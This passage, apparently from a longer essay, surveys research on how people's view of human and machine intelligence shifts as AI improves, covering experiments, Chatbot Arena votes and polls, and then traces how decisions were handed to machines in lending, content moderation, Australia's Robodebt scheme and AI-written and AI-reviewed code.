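*Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that people downgraded "agency", a trait that machines were acquiring. The paper reports three experiments with 920 participants in China. Agency is the capacity to think and act, which includes planning and communication. Psychologists contrast it with "experience", the capacity to feel things such as hunger and fear. Xu and colleagues expected people to credit machines with more and more agency, and cited AlphaGo as one reason.

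In the first experiment, one group read that robots had reached a remarkable level of agency, with ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot Ernie Bot as examples. Another group read that robots still had very little agency, with the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the four-legged robot Spot as examples. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, seven abilities that make up agency. The second experiment repeated this without the control group. In the third, everyone read about advances in robots' agency. Half then read that robots' behavior was enough to show that they had agency like ours, and the other half read that it was not enough, because the mechanisms behind that behavior are fundamentally different.

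| Experiment | Participants | Average rating of agency after reading that robots have it | Average rating after reading that they do not | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 4.65 | 5.20 (control group 5.01) | 0.59 |
| 2 | 350 | 4.85 | 5.27 | About 0.48 |
| 3 | 330 | 4.63 | 4.84 | About 0.23 |

The effect size here is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual ratings vary. For the high-agency and control groups in the first experiment, it is (5.01 − 4.65) ÷ 0.78 = 0.46. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. An effect of 0.46 means that if we picked one person at random from each group, the person from the control group would give agency the higher rating about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

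The drop is hard to interpret because the scale compared humans with robots. Xu and colleagues asked which abilities "are more essential for humans versus robots", rated from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). Someone who has just read that ChatGPT plans and communicates well has a reason to give a lower rating without changing their view of people. Every group's average also stayed above 4, the midpoint, so participants on average still considered agency more essential for humans.

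This probably explains much of the disagreement with Santoro and Monin, who asked only about being human. Xu and colleagues instead suggest that earlier studies found no drop because they tested features that people had long thought humans and machines shared, such as computation, and that already had low ratings. But Santoro and Monin's shared traits included logic and language, which few people would have considered unimportant.

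Xu and colleagues thought that people downgrade agency to keep humans distinct. To test this, they asked participants in the second experiment whether the boundary between people and machines seemed to be blurring. Those who had read about capable robots felt this more strongly, averaging 5.10 against 4.09. But this feeling statistically accounted for only about 0.08 of the 0.42-point drop, or a fifth. This gives some support to Tesler's explanation that people reserve intelligence for humans, but most of the drop came from something else, possibly the scale.

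In the third experiment, half of the participants read that robots work by different mechanisms, which is the argument from method that critics used against both Deep Blue and AlphaGo. This half rated agency higher than the other half did, though the difference was small and only just statistically significant. If the result is sound, denying that a machine really thinks may reduce the pressure to decide that thinking isn't special, because a person who says "it's only calculating" can keep the old criterion.

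Xu and colleagues found no change in how people rated experience, which averaged between 6.1 and 6.2 out of 7 in every group. Those ratings were already close to the top of the scale, so they had little room to rise.

### When machines lower people's view of people

Humanlike machines may also change the standard that people apply to one another. *AI-induced dehumanization*, by Kim and McGill, reports five studies of how people treat workers after encountering machines with social and emotional abilities. According to LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse*, participants who saw robots display emotional behavior, such as dancing, were more likely to support inhumane workplace practices, including replacing meals with shakes and housing workers in capsule dormitories. In another study, participants who had encountered an emotionally intelligent AI were less likely to avoid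 companies known for mistreating their employees.

Kim and McGill explain this in two steps. People attribute a humanlike mind to a machine that seems to have feelings, though a lesser mind than a person's. They then put people and machines in the same category, and their view of people moves down toward their view of the machine. The effect weakened when the machine had only cognitive abilities. It reversed when the robots had abilities that no human could have, and participants saw real people as more human.

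This fits Santoro and Monin's result better than it may seem. Their participants read about AI that people assumed had no personality or relationships, which drew attention to how people differ from it. Kim and McGill's participants encountered machines that seemed to have those traits. If both findings hold, AI makes people seem more special when it seems cold and less special when it seems warm.

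Kim and McGill's result is closest to renormalization, because people's idea of a normal mind expands to include machines. They did not measure a criterion shift, a label shift or a rising standard. Their result also complicates any survey that asks people to compare AI with humans, since respondents who come to think less of humans can rate a machine higher by comparison even if it hasn't improved.

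### Judging machines by what people find hard

People who can do hard tasks can usually do easier ones, so a student who can't add fractions will probably fail a hard equation. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people expect the same pattern from machines.

One study measured the difficulty of 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test by the share of people who got each one wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82 percent of the problems correctly, compared with 67 percent for people, but it was about as likely to miss a problem that nearly everyone can solve as one that most people get wrong.

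Dreyfuss and Raux then paid participants to predict how either a randomly chosen person or ChatGPT would do on a problem. For every 10 percentage point drop in people's success rate on a problem, participants lowered their estimate of a person's chances by about 6.5 points and ChatGPT's by about 3.2 points. The right adjustment for ChatGPT was roughly zero. Participants recognized that ChatGPT was different from a person, but they corrected for only about half of the difference.

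Participants made the same mistake when they learned from ChatGPT's results. After seeing it fail a problem, they lowered their opinion of it more if the problem was easy for people. After seeing it succeed, they raised their opinion more if the problem was hard for people.

An easy mistake can turn surprise at an AI's success into dismissal. For example, an observer might think an AI is equally likely to be "able" or "weak", and believe that an able system solves a certain hard problem 80 percent of the time and a weak one 10 percent. When the AI solves it, the odds that it is able rise from 1:1 to 8:1, or about 89 percent, and the observer is amazed. Then the AI miscounts the letters in a word, a mistake the observer expects from an able system 2 percent of the time and from a weak one 30 percent. The odds fall by a factor of 15, to 8:15, or about 35 percent. The observer now thinks less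 of the AI than before it solved the hard problem, and the solution looks like a fluke or a trick.

These numbers are invented, but each step follows the pattern that Dreyfuss and Raux found. The observer's opinion of the machine changed while their standard stayed the same, because the standard is based on an ordering of tasks that the machine doesn't follow. To an outsider, this would look exactly like the AI effect, because the observer was impressed by a feat one month and dismissive the next.

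The mistake affects what people do as well as what they believe. In another experiment, 117 participants repeatedly chose whether to give problems to people or to an AI, and saw the results. The AI succeeded 66 percent of the time on both easy and hard problems, while people succeeded 78 percent of the time on the easy ones and 23 percent on the hard ones, so the best choice was to use the AI only for the hard problems. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34 percent of participants ended up using it for everything. When Dreyfuss and Raux presented the same AI as a neutral "black box", only 15 percent did. Making an AI seem human apparently encourages people to expect that it will find the same problems easy or hard as they do.

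Dreyfuss and Raux also showed 905 current or expecting parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about parenting. The mistakes were equally useless, but some were easier to understand. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is no help, but a person could make that mistake. A recommendation for baby food is stranger. Parents who saw the stranger kind lost more trust in Dewey, although most of its answers were very useful. Later, 39 percent of them chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49 percent of those who saw the understandable kind.

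Failures on easy tasks can still be informative. Deep Blue could not say what checkmate is, which was good evidence that the program was narrow. Such a failure misleads people when they conclude from it that the machine's successes on hard tasks weren't real or won't happen again. ChatGPT 3.5 is also an old model, and newer models fail easy problems less often. As machines improve, how hard a task is for humans may become a better or worse guide to whether machines can do it, and the experiments cannot show which.

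### How a reference point rises

Each of these experiments observed people over minutes or weeks, so they provide little evidence about how standards change over years. Users' complaints that a chatbot has become worse raise the same question. These complaints are sometimes correct. A team led by Lingjiao Chen compared the March and June 2023 versions of ChatGPT's underlying model and found that they handled several tasks differently. But users would make the same complaint if the chatbot had stayed the same and they had come to expect more.

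Adaptation-level theory, which the psychologist Harry Helson set out in a 1964 book, explains how this could happen. People judge each thing against a reference point formed from their past experience with similar things. As the things they encounter get better, the reference point rises, and they judge the same thing more harshly.

Suppose a user's reference point starts at 30 on some scale of quality. Every quarter it moves halfway toward the best system available:

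new reference = old reference + ½ × (best system − old reference).

In three successive quarters, the best systems score 50, 60 and 70. The user also has an older system that always scores 50, and judges it by how far its score is above or below the reference.

| | Best system | User's reference | Judgment of the unchanged system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 30 | +20 |
| After quarter 1 | 50 | 40 | +10 |
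| After quarter 2 | 60 | 50 | 0 |
| After quarter 3 | 70 | 60 | −10 |

The unchanged system goes from impressive to disappointing in nine months. The best system improves by 10 points each quarter, but the user's reference also rises by 10 points, so the user rates the best system +10 every time. A user who always has the newest model would feel that nothing was happening. If progress then stopped at 70, the reference would keep rising, to 65 and then 67.5. The user's rating of the best system would fall to +5 and then +2.5, so the pause would feel like decline. Psychologists call this kind of pattern a hedonic treadmill.

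The example simplifies the theory, in which the reference combines everything a person has experienced, not just the best of it. The theory also doesn't predict how fast the reference moves. The halfway step is an assumption, and measuring the real pace requires people to judge an unchanged system repeatedly.

### Votes on unchanged language models

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, used votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models. A visitor types a request, gets answers from two anonymous models, and votes that one answer is better, that they are tied, or that both are bad. The visitor sees the models' names only after voting, so the vote can't depend on a model's reputation.

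Many of the models on the site never changed. Some were dated versions that companies promise not to alter, and others had published weights, the numbers that determine a model's behavior. Chen and colleagues excluded any name that could refer to a changing model, which left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of fixed models, cast between May 2023 and August 2024. They compared each pair only with itself over time, so a pair of weak models that received many bad votes throughout could not create a trend.

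For the same pair, the share of votes rating both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, or about 21 points a year. It averaged 17.1 percent over the whole period. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both the early period (May to October 2023) and the late one (February to August 2024). The share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5 to 23.3 percent overall. The late votes came about five months after the early ones on average, so this simple comparison gives about 1.5 points a month, close to the main estimate.

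When voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about two-thirds of the time. This share was flat in 2024, so voters did not become worse at telling the models apart. They behaved like a teacher who grows stricter and fails more students each year but still ranks them in the same order.

Chen and colleagues tested several rival explanations by repeating the calculation on votes that each explanation should not affect.

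| Rival explanation | Test | Monthly rise in "both are bad" |
|---|---|---|
| None (main estimate) | All votes on fixed pairs | 1.71 points |
| People asked harder questions | Only easy English requests with a single answer from each model | 1.30 points |
| Companies ran the same models differently | Only models whose answers stayed the same length | 1.16 points |
| The website changed | Only changes in voting between one edit of the page and the next | 1.03 points |
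| Stricter people joined | Only the same voters, compared with themselves | 1.90 points |

The rise shrank in some of these tests but did not disappear in any. It was 2.30 points a month when the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, though few votes met that condition. People who arrived a month later were also 1.25 points more likely to call both answers bad on their first recorded vote, so they apparently already had a higher standard when they arrived.

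The hardest explanation to exclude is that people asked harder questions, because the public data do not include the text of the requests. Chen and colleagues controlled for recorded features such as language and difficulty, and calculated that, on standard assumptions, unrecorded features would have to matter 36 times as much as the recorded ones to explain the rise. But the recorded features explain only about 2 percent of the variation in votes, so they are a poor guide to the unrecorded ones. In the most direct test, which used requests that many people had sent, the rise was about the same size, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. The site also identified voters only approximately, because it tracked them by network address, which several people can share.

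Adaptation-level theory explains two further results. First, voters who had just seen a strong model were no harsher in the next round, as expected if people judge against a reference point built up over long experience. Second, the trend was common across models. Of eighteen frequently judged fixed models, seventeen showed a significant rise in bad votes, and when Chen and colleagues subtracted the trend measured on other models, the average rise fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. A company tracking only its own model's approval would have concluded that the model was getting worse.

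On the site as a whole, a model drawn from the August 2024 contests would be expected to score about 78 percent against one from May 2023. Yet voters called both answers bad in 19.4 percent of contests at the start and 20.6 percent at the end. Over those fifteen months, these voters' standards rose about as fast as the models improved, as in the treadmill example.

The study is the best available measurement of a rising standard, but it can't show what raised it. The average quality of the models on the site rose at an almost constant rate, so anything else that grew steadily over those months could explain the change equally well. Growing hostility to AI is one possible cause, though American opinion of AI was improving at the time. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent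 in 2025.

The votes also cannot show whether people demanded more or noticed more, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. If voters had learned to spot invented facts, rejecting answers they had once accepted would be a justified revision, but if they had merely got used to better writing, they would be rejecting answers that were as useful as ever. The votes are not evidence of a criterion shift in either case, because nobody asked the voters whether writing takes intelligence. Arena's voters also chose to spend time comparing AI models, and the general public may adapt more slowly.

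### Whether the public thinks AI is getting smarter

To detect a shift in the public's criterion for intelligence, pollsters would have to ask the same question about the same task every year, such as whether translating a letter takes intelligence. They have instead asked whether AI is more intelligent than people. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs* (2026) notes that long-running comparable data are rare even on such broad questions.

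One exception is a YouGov survey that has asked American adults about robots twice a year since January 2021. According to Our World in Data's *Robot intelligence survey* (2026), respondents can agree that "most robots" are already more intelligent than humans, that robots will be able to surpass humans in the future, or that they never will. Most robots are machines such as vacuum cleaners and factory arms, so someone who thinks chatbots are smarter than people could truthfully deny that most robots are.

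YouGov has also asked whether AI will eventually become more intelligent than people, with "it already is" as one of the answers. In March 2024, 14 percent chose that answer and another 44 percent thought it was likely to happen (YouGov 2024). In March 2025, the figures were 13 percent and 47 percent (YouGov 2025). Both changes are smaller than the polls' margin of error of about 4 points. Between the two polls, OpenAI's o3 appeared and solved most of Chollet's original grid puzzles.

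We would expect a flat trend if the public's standard rose as fast as the machines improved, but also if most people weren't paying attention. In the 2025 poll, 31 percent said they never used AI tools and 13 percent were unsure whether they did. People who have not used the newest models have no experience that would raise their standard and no evidence that the machines have improved. The poll can't distinguish them from people who noticed the progress and adjusted to it.

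Small changes in the wording of a poll question affect answers more than a year of AI progress does. In a poll by Public First, 28 percent said that human-level AI had already arrived, about twice YouGov's figure, possibly because matching people is an easier standard than surpassing them. AI Impacts, a research group that reviewed public opinion surveys, found some in which only 6 or 10 percent thought AI was already smarter than humans. It warned that answers about when human-level AI will arrive also depend heavily on how the question is framed.

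By July 2026 people seemed more impressed, but YouGov had changed the question. In YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump*, 33 percent said AI could think better than the average person, 29 percent said worse, and 25 percent said about the same. More people rated AI better than worse on factual questions (44 percent to 18) and, by a small margin, on complex reasoning, but fewer did on creativity (25 percent to 37). People who used AI a lot rated it higher on all three. If regular use mainly raised people's standards, we might expect heavy users to rate it lower, but people who think well of AI are probably also more likely to use it.

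Ratings of AI against people should drift less than judgments of whether its answers are good enough, because the comparison includes a reference point. Gallup's figures are consistent with that. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans who said AI performs worse than people fell by 7 points for driving, 6 for financial advice and 5 for medical advice. Most of those who changed their answer moved to "about as well", and few to "better". Opinion of AI's abilities therefore rose slowly, even as the share who thought AI did more harm than good went back up to 39 percent.

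In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) surveyed the public over the same months as the Arena votes. They asked about 1,000 Americans a month to complete the phrase "AI is like" and collected nearly 12,000 usable metaphors, such as a tool, a brain, a friend and a thief. To score how humanlike each metaphor was, they used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". Calling AI a teacher counts as humanlike, for example, because "He is a teacher" is more probable than "It is a teacher".

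Between May 2023 and August 2024, the metaphors people used for AI became 34 percent more humanlike and 41 percent warmer. Cheng and colleagues report no similar rise in how competent AI seemed. While Arena's voters were rejecting more answers, the wider public was describing AI in more human terms. The two findings are compatible, because the voters judged particular answers and the metaphors describe a general impression. Together they show that people can raise their standard for what machines produce without seeing machines as less humanlike. The change in the metaphors is closer to the ELIZA effect than to the AI effect, and Kim and McGill's results suggest that it may lead people to treat one another worse.

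In the spring of 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 Americans how AI compared with professionals at 22 tasks and how it would compare in ten years. Each person answered questions on 15 of the tasks.

| Task | AI is better than professionals now | AI will be better in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
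| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 22% |
| Writing novels | 13% | 17% |

Respondents expected surprisingly little progress over the next ten years, and none in translation. Renormalization could explain this, since people who have stopped noticing how far translation programs have come have no trend to extend into the future. But some respondents may think that AI is close to its limit, or that a professional's work includes things no program will learn. YouGov asked these questions before AI solved hundreds of open mathematical problems in the autumn, so the answers about scientific research are the most likely to have changed since.

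## Decisions handed to machines, 1954 to 2026

In its polls, YouGov asked whether AI is better than professionals at various tasks, but not who now makes the decisions in those tasks. Machines took over some of those decisions long before anyone had used a chatbot.

Deciding whether to lend someone money or release a prisoner has traditionally required judgment, which means weighing the facts of each case when no rule settles the answer. Since the 1950s, researchers have disagreed about how much of this work machines can do and how much people should let them do.

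### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared predictions about people based on expert judgment with predictions from formulas that combined the same facts in a fixed way. He reviewed about 20 studies of outcomes such as whether a parolee would stay out of jail, and the experts did not clearly beat the formula in any of them. Later researchers found that experts had no advantage even when they had extra information, such as interviews. In a 1996 preface quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that no more than 5 percent of 136 studies had favored the experts.

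The formulas still depended on people's observations. In one early comparison, psychiatric staff and an equation both predicted how patients would respond to shock therapy. The equation did much better, even though a staff meeting judged the results, which probably favored the staff's predictions. But the "facts" in the equation were rather vague impressions of the kind psychiatrists form in their daily work. The equation replaced only the step of combining those impressions into a prediction.

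*The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979), by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, presents evidence that formulas beat expert intuition even when they give every factor equal weight. To use such a formula, a lender could measure how many standard deviations an applicant is above or below average on each factor, then add the good factors and subtract the bad ones. Someone who is 1 standard deviation above average in income, 0.5 above in years at the same job and 2 above in missed payments would score 1 + 0.5 − 2 = −0.5, slightly below the average applicant's score of 0. Dawes thought that people are good at knowing which factors matter but bad at combining them.

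Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, points out that the prediction problems Meehl studied have a small set of possible outcomes and machine-readable data, and that researchers judge the predictions only on average. These conditions make a formula hard to beat. If 70 of every 100 prisoners with a certain record stay out of jail after release, a formula that predicts success for all of them is right 70 times. An expert who tries to pick out the 30 who will fail, but knows nothing useful beyond the record, is right 58 times on average (0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30).

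The expert can do better than the formula only by knowing something relevant that it leaves out. Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should overrule it. But in later work with Dawes and David Faust, Meehl argued that experts who are free to overrule a formula find too many such exceptions.

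Many decisions require more than predicting what someone will do. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) opens with a Pennsylvania parole board that considered prisoners with maximum sentences of two years or more once they had served half of the maximum. A formula may estimate a prisoner's chance of committing another crime better than the board can, but it can't settle how much risk the public should bear or whether the prisoner has been punished enough.

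### Weizenbaum on deciding and choosing

Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written ELIZA, published *Computer Power and Human Reason* in 1976, after some psychiatrists had proposed using programs like his for therapy. According to Just Tech's summary of the book, he distinguished deciding, a computation that can ultimately be programmed, from choosing, which is a product of judgment and can take account of nonmathematical things such as emotions. He accepted that AI might be possible, but argued that we should never let computers make important decisions because they will always lack human qualities such as compassion and wisdom.

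Weizenbaum's argument was mainly moral and did not depend on computers making bad decisions. John McCarthy had asked what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer. The question appalled Weizenbaum because he thought we should ask what we ought to hand over to computers, not what we can.

Meehl's evidence therefore does not refute Weizenbaum, who could accept that formulas make better forecasts. The two positions conflict over decisions that combine a forecast with a choice, as parole does. One solution is to separate the forecast from the choice. Dawes discussed a case in which the Denver police needed a new bullet. Ballistics experts rated bullets for how well they would stop a suspect, how badly they would injure him and how much they would endanger bystanders. It was up to the city, not the experts, to decide how much each rating should count, and a formula then combined the ratings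 with equal weights.

Weizenbaum compares computers with people at their best, which weakens his argument. A parole board with ten minutes for each prisoner may not show much compassion or wisdom either. His defenders can reply that a person who decides badly can at least feel ashamed and answer for it. That is a reason to keep someone responsible for the decision, but not necessarily to have that person make the forecast.

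### Whose judgment a rule carries out

Some people would object that a machine following a fixed rule makes no judgment. If a town council fines every driver a camera catches at 20 over the limit, the camera carries out a judgment the council made in advance. Similarly, a program that refuses a loan to everyone with fewer than 600 points carries out the judgment of the manager who chose 600.

The objection is right about who is responsible. But a clerk with discretion could have noticed the equivalent of a broken leg, while the manager who wrote the rule has never heard of the applicant. The judgment is now made by someone who thought about cases of that kind, perhaps years earlier, instead of someone who sees the case. If nobody can consider the individual case, discretion has been lost even though a person wrote the rule.

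The objection also depends on the author knowing what the rule will do. Turing had already answered Lovelace that knowing a fact does not mean knowing all its consequences. Weizenbaum devoted a chapter of his book to programs that nobody understood anymore because so many people had changed them over the years. The objection is even weaker for a program that learned from examples. Its developers chose the examples and the goal, but no one chose the rule it follows, so it is hard to attribute each of its decisions to them.

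### Four degrees of handover

People can hand over more or less of a decision. Suppose a company uses a program to sort job applications:

| Degree | What the program does | When a person looks |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Ranks the applicants | Always, because nothing happens until the recruiter decides |
| A default that a person may change | Lists applicants whom it will reject on Friday | Before Friday, if the recruiter chooses to |
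| A decision open to appeal | Rejects applicants immediately | Only if an applicant complains |
| A decision nobody reviews | Rejects applicants immediately, with no way to complain | Never |

When a program only gives advice, a person still makes the decision. The official procedure can be misleading, however, because a recruiter who approves every ranking without reading it is accepting the program's advice by default.

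One sign that people have handed a decision to a machine is how rarely they overrule it. But a rate close to zero is ambiguous, because the machine may almost always be right or people may have stopped checking. To find out which, someone would have to re-examine a random sample of decisions, including those that drew no complaint.

### Credit scoring and loan approval

In the first half of the twentieth century, a loan officer or bank manager usually decided who could borrow, often after an interview, and judged character as well as income. The American company Fair, Isaac sold its first credit scoring system in 1958. In 1989 it introduced a general score that many lenders could use, based on borrowers' credit bureau files.

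A scoring system gives an applicant points for facts such as a record of paying on time, and lenders usually scale the total so that adding a fixed number of points doubles the odds of repayment. If 30 borrowers repay for every one who does not at 600 points, and every 20 points double those odds, the odds are 60 to 1 at 620 and 120 to 1 at 640. If a good loan earns the lender $100 and a bad one costs it $3,000, the lender breaks even at 30 to 1, so it should lend to people who score above 600. The lender uses the estimated odds to choose a cutoff, based on how much profit it wants and whom it is willing to turn away.

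Lending fits Recht's conditions almost perfectly. The borrower repays or doesn't, the data are already in a computer, and the lender cares about the average result over thousands of loans. Credit scoring is much less satisfactory for a reliable person who has the same score as unreliable ones.

The share of loans that machines approve varies widely between lenders. Upstart, an American online lender, reported that 91 percent of its loans in the last quarter of 2024 were fully automated, meaning that nobody at the company had to be involved. This is probably near the top of the range, because Upstart sells automated lending. The figure covers only loans that people received, so it does not show how many refusals were automatic. Mortgage lenders in the United States generally keep people more involved. Since the mid-1990s they have used programs that can approve an application quickly, but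 a human underwriter can review applications the program does not approve.

When lenders overrule a credit score, they call a loan to someone below the cutoff a low-side override and a refusal of someone above it a high-side override. Banks commonly track both but seldom publish the numbers, so there is no good general figure for how often people overrule scores. An American lender must give a refused applicant specific reasons or say how to get them, and the applicant can dispute errors in the credit file. A dispute can correct the data, but it does not oblige a person to reconsider the decision.

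In ordinary speech, all this is a "credit check" or a "credit score". Lenders call it "automated underwriting".

### Content moderation

On early internet forums, volunteers decided which posts to delete. The large platforms later employed thousands of people to review posts that users had reported. Automated moderation began with copyright enforcement. In 2007 YouTube introduced Content ID, which compares each uploaded video with files supplied by rights holders. Platforms now also use programs trained on past removals to detect nudity, spam, hate speech and other prohibited material. These programs can delete a post, show it to fewer people or suspend an account.

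The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give a statement of reasons each time they restrict a post or account. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) lists what the statement must contain, including the facts the platform relied on, the rule the content broke, how to seek redress and whether the platform used automated means. Platforms also send these statements to a public database, which *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) dates to September 2023. *Automated Transparency* (2024) notes that earlier reports aggregated decisions over periods of six months or more, so outsiders had little information about individual decisions.

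The database records how a post was found separately from how the decision about it was made, since a program can flag a post and leave the decision to a person. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023) analyzed 156 million statements from the database's first months. Platforms reported that they had used automation both to find and to decide on most of the rule-breaking content, but X, formerly Twitter, reported that people had made all of its decisions.

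These figures depend on the accuracy of the platforms' own reports. *The DSA Transparency Database* compared 353 million records from the first 100 days with the platforms' separate transparency reports and found many inconsistencies, the most at X. *Automated Transparency* adds that the database's structure leaves platforms a lot of discretion over what they disclose. A single percentage for the whole database would mostly reflect the platforms that submit the most statements.

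TikTok reported that it removed about 189 million videos worldwide in the second quarter of 2025, about 164 million of them (87 percent) automatically, and restored about 7.5 million after further review. The number restored was equal to about 4 percent of all removals, including those made by people.

How often people overrule an automated decision depends on who complains. In the first half of 2021, YouTube's Content ID system made about 722 million copyright claims, nearly all without a person's involvement. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1 percent of them and won about 60 percent of those disputes. The 2.2 million claims they overturned were about 0.3 percent of the total. The true error rate is probably between 0.3 and 60 percent, since uploaders with a good case are more likely to object, but many of them don't bother.

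In the EU, users can appeal most automated decisions to remove a post, and the platform may not rely solely on automated means to settle the complaint. People usually say that "the algorithm" or the platform took a post down, and the companies call the work "content moderation".

### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Australia pays many welfare benefits every two weeks and reduces them when the recipient earns money. Before 2015, if tax records suggested that a recipient had earned more than they had declared, a government officer examined the case and could ask the employer for pay records. Officers handled about 20,000 of these cases a year.

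The scheme later known as Robodebt replaced most of this work. From 2016, a program compared tax records with benefit records and sent up to 20,000 letters a week to people whose figures did not match. Recipients now had to prove what they had earned, sometimes years earlier. If they did not, the program divided their annual income evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year and calculated a debt.

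For example, a woman might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half, correctly declaring that she is earning nothing. The program spreads her annual income of A$13,000 evenly across the year, which gives A$500 for every fortnight, including those when she had no job. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight (a simplified version of the real rules), she appears to have received A$200 too much in each of 13 fortnights, and gets a bill for A$2,600 that she does not owe.

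Averaged income often differed from what people with irregular work earned in a given fortnight, and the law based benefits on actual fortnightly income. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court judgment that approved a settlement in 2021. Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission into the scheme, called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in her 2023 report.

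Recipients could ask for a review and then appeal to a tribunal. In early 2017, officials acknowledged that about one in five people who had received letters owed nothing once they had explained their income. Tribunal members ruled in individual cases that averaging could not prove a debt, but each successful appeal corrected only one debt. The department did not contest those rulings in a higher forum, where they would have become public, and kept using the method. The government abandoned it only in November 2019, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

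Robodebt is the clearest example of a rule that applies the judgment of the people who made it. The program only did arithmetic, and Holmes held officials and ministers responsible for the method and for continuing to use it. But those officials had judged a category of people, and in many cases nobody judged whether a particular person owed the money until that person objected.

The department called its system the "Online Compliance Intervention". Critics and journalists called it "Robodebt", which became the common name and the one the Royal Commission used.

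### Programming

Programmers have traditionally decided what a program should do and how to write it. At many companies, a programmer submits each change as a "pull request", and a colleague reads it before it becomes part of the product.

Before February 2025, AI wrote only a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's code. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), citing the company's stock market filing, puts Claude's share of code contributions in September at over 90 percent. The two figures may cover different kinds of code, since Anthropic's leaders had already estimated 90 percent or more when they included scripts and experimental code.

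The share of code that Claude writes differs from the share of decisions it makes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. Claude took about ten actions per instruction. The study left out sessions with no person taking part, which are a substantial share of use, so it probably understates how much people hand over to Claude.

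Planning may be changing too. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (September 2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, and people still supervised the work. The company says in its filing that it does not expect to be able to use Claude safely to build Claude's successors without meaningful human supervision.

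Over a year, Anthropic's staff steadily became less likely to correct, redirect or take over from Claude. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded without correction 76 percent of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged these successes, and staff might also have corrected Claude less because they had come to trust it.

Claude also checks code. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that a team of AI agents reviews nearly every pull request at the company. The share that received substantive comments rose from 16 to 54 percent after Anthropic introduced the system, and engineers marked fewer than 1 percent of its findings as incorrect. The system cannot approve changes, and approval is "still a human call". Formally, then, Claude's code is only a suggestion until a person accepts it. But the company also describes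 human review as a bottleneck, and says its customers report that many of their pull requests are only skimmed.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of completed pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, AI had written about 90 percent of the pull requests.

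| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person wrote a comment on it | About 39% | About 21% |
| An AI reviewed it | About 19% | About 84% |

Pull requests had tripled while the number of reviewers had grown by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer kept writing comments on about three a month and roughly doubled the number they approved without comment. Late in the period, the company also began letting a program approve some changes. By April 2026, about a third of pull requests went through without review by a second person. The developers who submitted them may have read the code, but the records can't show how carefully.

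People still turned down some of the work. The share of pull requests that the company accepted fell from 91 to 85 percent, though those not accepted include changes that their own authors abandoned. The company did not have to undo accepted changes more often than before. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that this measure would miss defects that take longer to appear. The stable rate could mean that AI reviewers are catching what people used to catch, or that nobody has found the problems yet.

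People openly call this AI. Programmers talk about "AI coding" and "coding agents", and the company that He and colleagues studied labeled the pull requests "created-by-ai".

### The four cases by degree and name

| Case | Who decided before | Degree of handover | What people call it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Loan officers and bank managers | Nobody reviews many approvals of online loans. For mortgages, an underwriter may reconsider an application that the program did not approve. | Credit check, credit score |
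| Content moderation | Volunteers, then paid moderators | Mostly decisions open to appeal | The algorithm, content moderation |
| Robodebt, 2016 to 2019 | Government compliance officers | Decisions open to appeal | Robodebt |
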